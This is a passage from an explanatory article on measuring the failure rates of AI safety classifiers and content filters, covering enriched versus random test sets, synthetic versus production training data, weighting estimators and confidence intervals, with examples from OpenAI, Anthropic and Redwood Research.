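OpenAI faced the same shortage of examples, though it was trying to improve ChatGPT's replies rather than train a filter. Clinicians helped it write detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, and it built test sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of its three concerns. It chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic.

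OpenAI also estimated the change in real traffic. For psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable replies on the difficult conversations rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5, so bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimates a reduction of 65% in production. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% on the difficult conversations and about 80% in production. For suicide and self-harm, they were 61% and 65%. A selected test can therefore overstate how much a change helps in ordinary use, although the production estimates are also imperfect. OpenAI explains in a footnote that detecting enough of these rare conversations means accepting false positives, and its clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time when they rated the same replies.

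A later OpenAI post on risks that become clear only over time also describes a check on everyday chats. In internal tests, replies in these chats remained "broadly comparable" after the change, and users had no meaningful preference.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Language models also summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' messages.

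The 0.076% in the table is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. The screening step makes the search practical but misses some cases. In a validation test, the small model kept almost 90% of conversations with at least a moderate sign of any of the problems. If it misses severe cases at the same rate and the published figure isn't corrected for this, the true share is closer to 0.084%. Screening may also miss some kinds of conversation more often than others, which would make the remaining ones unrepresentative of the problem.

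The second step also adds uncertainty. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but this means a conversation that a human rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" counts as agreement. If moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, a small tendency to rate too high could account for a large part of the severe total.

The study also found that about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A developer enriching by topic could search efficiently by looking only at the first group, but would miss any examples in the second. Software accounts for about 40% of Claude's use, so even a low rate there could add up to many conversations.

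### Finding examples compared with generating them

OpenAI's older experiments include the most useful comparison of real and synthetic data for this purpose. Markov and colleagues trained a filter on about 90,000 labelled public texts, then added 69,000 curated synthetic texts, and then 60,000 labelled production texts. They also trained a version on the public texts and 100,000 unlabelled production texts. This version used domain adversarial training, which trains a network to represent texts from two sources so that a second network can't tell the sources apart. The table gives each version's AUPRC on production texts.

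| Category | Public texts | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and labelled production | Public and unlabelled production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.730 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 | 0.491 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 | 0.529 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 | 0.369 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 | 0.281 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 | 0.759 |
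| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 | 0.643 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.453 |

The synthetic texts raised AUPRC by an average of 0.07, and the labelled production texts raised it by a further 0.26. For self-harm, one of the rarest categories, the synthetic texts hardly helped, while the production texts raised AUPRC from 0.09 to 0.62. The comparison isn't entirely fair to synthetic data, because the team had made much of it to correct particular weaknesses, such as the bias against groups of people, and not to cover self-harm. The team also added the production texts to the synthetic ones, so the effect of the production texts alone is unknown. GPT-3 was also much worse at writing than current models.

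The last column suggests why the production texts helped so much. Even without labels, they raised AUPRC by an average of 0.15 over the public texts alone, about twice the gain from synthetic examples. Production texts were usually much longer than public ones and often contained worked examples for the model to follow. The filter therefore probably struggled largely because it hadn't been trained on text with the form of real traffic, and synthetic text can't fix that unless it has the same form.

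More recent evidence suggests that generated text lacks variety. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used modified versions of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen to turn neutral sentences into toxic ones. They then trained models to rewrite toxic text politely, using either these sentences or ones written by people. The models trained on synthetic data always did worse, by up to 30% on a combined measure. The researchers attribute this to the generators' small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. They tested rewriting, not classification, but a filter trained on the same few insults could miss toxic text that doesn't use them, as could a filter trained on the results of a short keyword list.

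*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a similar problem with style, describing generated prompts as so clean, explicit and grammatically uniform that a classifier learns the signs of generation instead of the safety policy. Its developers base each generated prompt, harmful or harmless, on a real one or one from an existing benchmark. Language models tend to write more than they are asked to, so the developers also adjust the requested lengths and keep short, fragmentary prompts in the data.

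Generated data does better in some general classification tasks. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found that simple classifiers trained only on synthetic text matched those trained on real text on at least one task.

Developers can generate training examples when they can't find them. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) gives three reasons to do so: the harmful material may be scarce, legally restricted, or unsafe for people to write. Generation can also produce a case that no keyword rule would select, such as a death that the text only implies, but only if someone thinks of that case first or the generator arrives at it while varying another.

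## Measuring failure rates on unselected data

A team can build a training set from keyword matches, generated text or anything else that helps the classifier learn. To measure how often the classifier will fail in use, the team needs a test set sampled at random from the natural distribution, or one sampled with known selection probabilities that it can correct for.

### Why results on enriched data don't carry over

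Precision is the simplest case. At prevalence p, a share p(1 − FNR) of all texts are injurious and rejected, and a share (1 − p)FPR are harmless and rejected, so:

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

Ziegler and colleagues' baseline classifier, trained without adversarial examples, missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in their unselected test set and rejected 25.5% of the harmless snippets. At those error rates, its precision depends heavily on how common injuries are.

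| Test set | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 2.4% | 9% |
| Enriched like the training set | 10% | 30% |
| Balanced | 50% | 80% |

In the enriched set, the classifier would reject about two harmless snippets for each injury it caught. In use, it would reject ten.

This calculation changes only the prevalence, but keyword selection also changes which texts are in the test set, and that can change the FNR and FPR. In the earlier fight-scene example, fights made up 5% of natural snippets and 31% of the enriched set. Suppose a classifier catches every injury in a fight but misses 1% of the injuries in other scenes. Other scenes contain 39% of the injuries in natural text but only 7% of those in the enriched set, so the FNR is 0.39% on natural text and 0.07% on the enriched set. If the classifier also rejects 90% of harmless fights and 23% of other harmless scenes,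 its FPR is 25% on natural text and 39% on the enriched set. Testing on enriched data would therefore understate this classifier's FNR by a factor of more than five and overstate its FPR.

Even on natural data, a team can miss a classifier's failures if it measures only accuracy. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report precision and recall instead. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million online comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its precision was 58% and it found only a third of the toxic comments.

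Precision is easy to estimate, because people can label a sample of what the filter rejected. Estimating recall requires finding the toxic comments that the filter accepted, which made up 4.1% of all accepted comments. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes labels for about 2,250 randomly sampled accepted comments. The baseline injury classifier let through about 2 injuries in 73,000 accepted snippets, so an estimate with the same relative error would take about 3.5 million labels. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises developers who scan logs for a behaviour to also review a sample of the logs that the scanner did not flag.

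### Redwood's unselected test

Redwood estimated that each label cost 33 cents, so having two people label each of the 100,033 unselected test snippets would have cost about $66,000, more than labelling the whole training set.

The team chose the thresholds to limit the loss of quality, then checked that loss directly. For each of 5,000 prompts, people compared a completion that passed the filter with an unfiltered one. A preference of 50% means filtering made no difference.

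| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | FPR | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched stories (baseline) | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% ± 0.7 |
| With handwritten examples | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% ± 0.7 |
| With paraphrases as well | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% ± 0.7 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 0.180% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% ± 0.7 |

Ziegler and colleagues conclude that filtering did not significantly reduce quality. That is slightly generous, since the interval for the third classifier ends just below 50%, but a loss of less than one percentage point hardly matters here. They attribute much of the low FNR to the strict thresholds and caution that such thresholds may not be practical for other tasks. A filter that rejected a quarter of a chatbot's harmless answers might be unusable if the chatbot could not write another one.

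The nine misses in the table come from only four snippets, because the classifiers tended to miss the same ones. The researchers judged one of the four to be clearly injurious. Its prompt ends "I won't die forgotten", and the completion implies that someone called Alex did. In another, a character tells Logan he didn't look so good when they last met, which could mean Logan was hurt, ill or drunk. The labellers had no "Unsure" option for such cases.

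Labelling mistakes can also hide misses. Suppose each of the two labellers overlooks 5% of injuries, independently of the other. They will then both overlook the same six or so injuries in the test set, three times as many as the baseline classifier is known to have missed. If the classifier accepts those six snippets, the test counts them as correct. Two people are also likely to overlook the same subtle injuries, which would make the number higher. An FNR of 0.08% is therefore close to the limit of what these labels can measure.

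### How much two misses can show

With so few misses, chance has a large effect on the measured FNR. The exact 95% interval for two misses among 2,447 injuries runs from 0.01% to 0.30%, so the true FNR could be anywhere from an eighth of the measured 0.08% to nearly four times it. At a true rate of 0.30%, a classifier would miss about seven injuries on average and would have only a 2.5% chance of missing two or fewer. At 0.01%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of missing two or more. For three misses, the interval runs from 0.03% to 0.36%, which overlaps almost entirely with the interval for two.

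Since all four classifiers scored the same snippets, one can also compare them snippet by snippet. Only injuries that one classifier caught and the other missed help to rank the two. The baseline and the version with paraphrases missed the same two injuries. The baseline and the final classifier each missed one that the other caught. The version with handwritten examples missed the same two as the baseline and one more, but a single disagreement could easily be due to chance. Reaching the usual 5% significance level would take at least six disagreements, all in favour of the same classifier.

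Ranking the classifiers would require a much larger test. Suppose one classifier misses 0.08% of injuries and another 0.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a separate random test set for each, a team would need about 59,000 injuries in each set, or 2.4 million snippets at the natural prevalence. Using the same snippets for both classifiers would reduce the number needed, but probably not enough to make the test practical.

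Ziegler and colleagues partly got around the problem by raising the thresholds, which produced more misses to compare. They saw no meaningful difference between the classifiers on ordinary stories at 20 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1. This is better evidence that adversarial training did no harm than comparing two misses with three, but classifiers that perform equally well at a loose threshold may still differ at a strict one.

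Their adversarial tests did show a difference between the classifiers. Contractors using the rewriting tools needed 13 minutes on average to find an injury that the baseline classifier missed, and 26 minutes to find one that the final classifier missed. Without the tools, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. These differences are well outside the margins of error. But the times can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary stories, because nobody knows how likely a contractor was to arrive at any particular text.

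### From missed injuries to injurious stories

Readers are affected by how many accepted completions contain an injury, which the FNR does not measure because it is a share of injuries. Of the roughly 72,700 test snippets that the baseline classifier accepted, two were injurious, or 2.8 in 100,000. Without a filter, the rate would be about 2,400 in 100,000.

The figure of 2.8 in 100,000 only approximates the failure rate of the finished system. That system uses rejection sampling, which generates completions until the classifier accepts one, so nearly every prompt ends up with an accepted completion. In the test set, each prompt has only one completion, and the prompt drops out of the calculation if the classifier rejects that completion. Prompts that often lead to rejection are therefore under-represented among the accepted snippets.

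Suppose there are only two prompts, a picnic and a battle, and the generator writes 1,000 completions for each.

| Prompt | Completions | Accepted | Accepted and injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Battle | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

One in 1,000 accepted completions is injurious. In use, however, the system returns one accepted completion for each prompt submitted, and one in 100 of those returned for the battle prompt will be injurious. If people submit the two prompts equally often, the failure rate is one in 200, five times the simple estimate.

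The correction weights each accepted snippet by one over its prompt's acceptance probability. Picnic snippets get a weight of 1.11 (1/0.9) and battle snippets a weight of 10 (1/0.1). Each prompt's snippets then have a total weight of 1,000, and the injurious snippet has a weight of 10, so the estimate is 10/2,000, or one in 200.

Ziegler and colleagues estimated each prompt's acceptance probability by generating 100 more completions and running the classifiers on them. The table compares their weighted estimates with the unweighted share of accepted snippets that were injurious, calculated from the published error rates. All figures are per 100,000 completions.

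| Training data | Simple share | Weighted estimate | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched stories (baseline) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| With handwritten examples | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| With paraphrases as well | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

The final classifier has the lowest estimated failure rate, but the intervals overlap so much that this is only weak evidence that it fails less often. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that the intervals are probably too narrow. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed prompts to see how much the estimate varies. Bootstrapping can't account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the original sample.

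That could be serious because the weights ranged from 1 to 100. They should add up to roughly 100,000, about the number of prompts in the test. An estimate of 3.0 in 100,000 therefore implies that the baseline's two misses had a combined weight of only about 3, so both probably followed prompts whose completions the classifier usually accepted. A single miss after a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 100 in 100,000. Even if no such misses exist, the bootstrap interval looks too narrow. The exact interval for two misses extends to about seven, and seven misses with an average weight of 1.5 would give 11 in 100,000, above the published limit of 7.

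### Weighting an enriched test set

A team may still want to enrich its test set, because random sampling yields few injuries per text labeled. It can do so without bias if it sets each text's probability of entering the test set in advance and weights each text by one over that probability.

Suppose a particular missed injury has probability π of being selected for the test set. If selected, it adds 1/π to the weighted total, and otherwise it adds nothing, so on average it adds π × 1/π = 1. The weighted total therefore equals, on average, the number of missed injuries in the whole collection, whatever probabilities the team chose. Likewise, the weighted total of all injuries equals, on average, the number of injuries in the collection, so dividing the first total by the second estimates the FNR. Statisticians call such a weighted total a Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

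Suppose a team has a million snippets, of which 24,000 are injurious. A keyword rule matches 20,000 snippets. The team labels a random quarter of the matches and a random 1% of the other 980,000.

| Group | Snippets | Labelled | Weight | Injuries found | Missed by classifier | Weighted injuries | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the rule | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 1,500 | 3 | 6,000 | 12 |
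| Does not match | 980,000 | 9,800 | 100 | 180 | 1 | 18,000 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,800 | | 1,680 | 4 | 24,000 | 112 |

The FNR appears to be 4/1,680, or 0.24%, without weights, but it is 112/24,000, or 0.47%, with them. One missed injury outside the keyword group accounts for 89% of the weighted misses, so the estimate would have been 0.05% if the classifier had caught it and 0.88% if the classifier had missed one more injury outside that group. The exact interval for one miss in 180 extends to about 3%, and three quarters of all injuries are outside the keyword group, so the overall FNR could be above 2%.

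The weights removed the bias, but the estimate is still very imprecise. If the team had labeled 14,800 random snippets instead, it would have found only about 355 injuries rather than 1,680. But about 266 of them would have lacked the keywords, compared with 180 in the enriched test set. The enriched set therefore provides less information about injuries without the keywords, which are the ones most likely to get past the filter.

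### The need for a known, positive chance

As with the implied deaths in the earlier example, weighting cannot correct for texts that had no chance of selection. Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, therefore require every text to have a known chance of selection, no lower than some positive minimum. They write for economists who use AI to measure things like the share of newspaper articles that discuss economic uncertainty. They point out that social scientists sometimes check only documents with certain keywords but then apply the classifier to all documents.

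*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains why this is risky. A language model's errors are likely to depend on the words in a text, so its performance on texts with the keywords may be a poor guide to its performance on the rest. Restricting the whole study to texts with the keywords would make the estimate valid, but only for those texts.

Evaluators also need to know each conversation's chance of selection. Companies often review conversations because a user complained or an automatic tool flagged them, and nobody knows how likely any given conversation was to be reviewed. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show how unequal selection can bias an estimate, using a collection of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which responses that users had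 rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. Labelling more responses narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias, so the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

### Oversampling likely mistakes instead of keywords

Enriching a test set is more useful if the team oversamples texts that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Carlson and Dell show that an estimate of an average, such as the prevalence of injuries, is most precise when each text's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. If a classifier gets 4% of one group of texts wrong and 0.01% of another, the first group's error rate is 400 times the second's, so the team should sample the first group at 20 times the rate. Nobody knows these error rates in advance, so Carlson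 and Dell suggest using signs of difficulty, such as how uncertain the classifier is. For rare classes, they also suggest favouring texts whose numerical representations are close to the representation of a short description of the class. Unlike a keyword filter, these methods can give every text some chance of selection.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to search police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, follows this approach. Among the reports the model had flagged, the study oversampled those scoring between 0.30 and 0.95, where most of the errors were expected, and took only 100 from above that range and 25 from below it. Texts that a model confidently classes as negative are usually the largest group, so each labelled text from that group has to represent many others. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about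 AI, 350 labelled passages represent 22,703 that no run of the model had marked as positive, so one missed positive among the 350 would represent about 65 passages on average.

Wei and colleagues measured how many labels such methods save when estimating how much toxicity their keyword filter missed. They had a RoBERTa classifier score the accepted comments, sorted them into equal-sized groups by score, and labelled a few from each group. They then used the remaining labels mainly in the groups where the first ones varied most. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst had no advantage. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide whether each sampled comment is toxic. Halving the number of labels is useful at a prevalence of 4.1%, but Redwood would still need more than a million to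 measure its failure rate to within a fifth.

The classifier's own scores can also make an estimate more precise. The team averages the scores over the whole collection, then uses labelled texts to correct the average. In the earlier example, upsampling raised the average score to 8% when the true prevalence was 2.45%. In a random labelled sample, the scores would exceed the labels by about 5.5 percentage points on average, and subtracting this gives roughly the right prevalence. Carlson and Dell show that the corrected estimate remains valid however bad the scores are, though bad scores make it less precise. The scores help little in counting missed injuries, because the classifier gives these the same low scores as harmless text. For that, the team would need a second model that can tell the two apart.

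### Failures too rare to observe

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted completion in a million is injurious, a team would need about three million labelled completions without a single failure, by the same arithmetic as in the search for rare positives. To claim a lower failure rate than it can test for, the team has to rely on an assumption in place of the missing data.

One option is to extrapolate from higher thresholds. Suppose a classifier misses 80 injuries at a threshold of 0.1, 40 at 0.03 and 20 at 0.01. If the number keeps halving each time the threshold falls by a factor of about three, the classifier will miss 10 at 0.003 and 5 at 0.001. This assumes that the pattern holds at scores for which the team has little or no data. The assumption fails if the classifier gives some kind of injury, such as an implied death, a score near zero, because lowering the threshold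 then stops reducing the number of misses.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that future work could use a version of adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 in 20 injuries scores below 0.1, 1 in 10 of that group scores below 0.01, and 1 in 5 of that smaller group scores below 0.002, then 1 in 1,000 injuries scores below 0.002. A team could estimate each fraction from a few hundred examples, but only if it could produce new examples at every stage that were typical of natural injuries with such low scores. Editing known injuries doesn't guarantee this, as the shortcomings of Redwood's paraphrases and rewrites show.

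A third option is to compare several models. If at least three models make errors independently of one another, and each is better than chance, the pattern of their agreements and disagreements is enough to work out how often each one is wrong, without human labels. Dell and Rambachan doubt that AI models' errors are independent, because the models have similar designs and training data, and studies have found that they tend to fail on the same items.

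The errors of Redwood's classifiers clearly weren't independent. If they had been, the chance that all four classifiers would miss the same injury anywhere in the test set would have been about one in 600 million, yet all four missed one. The classifiers shared a pretrained model and most of their training data, so a gap in either could affect all four. Dell and Rambachan describe a more cautious method, which uses labeled data to set a limit on how strongly the models' errors could be related, and reports a range instead of a single estimate. The missing labels then matter less, but the team has to assume that the models' errors are no more closely related on its own texts than on the texts used to set the limit.
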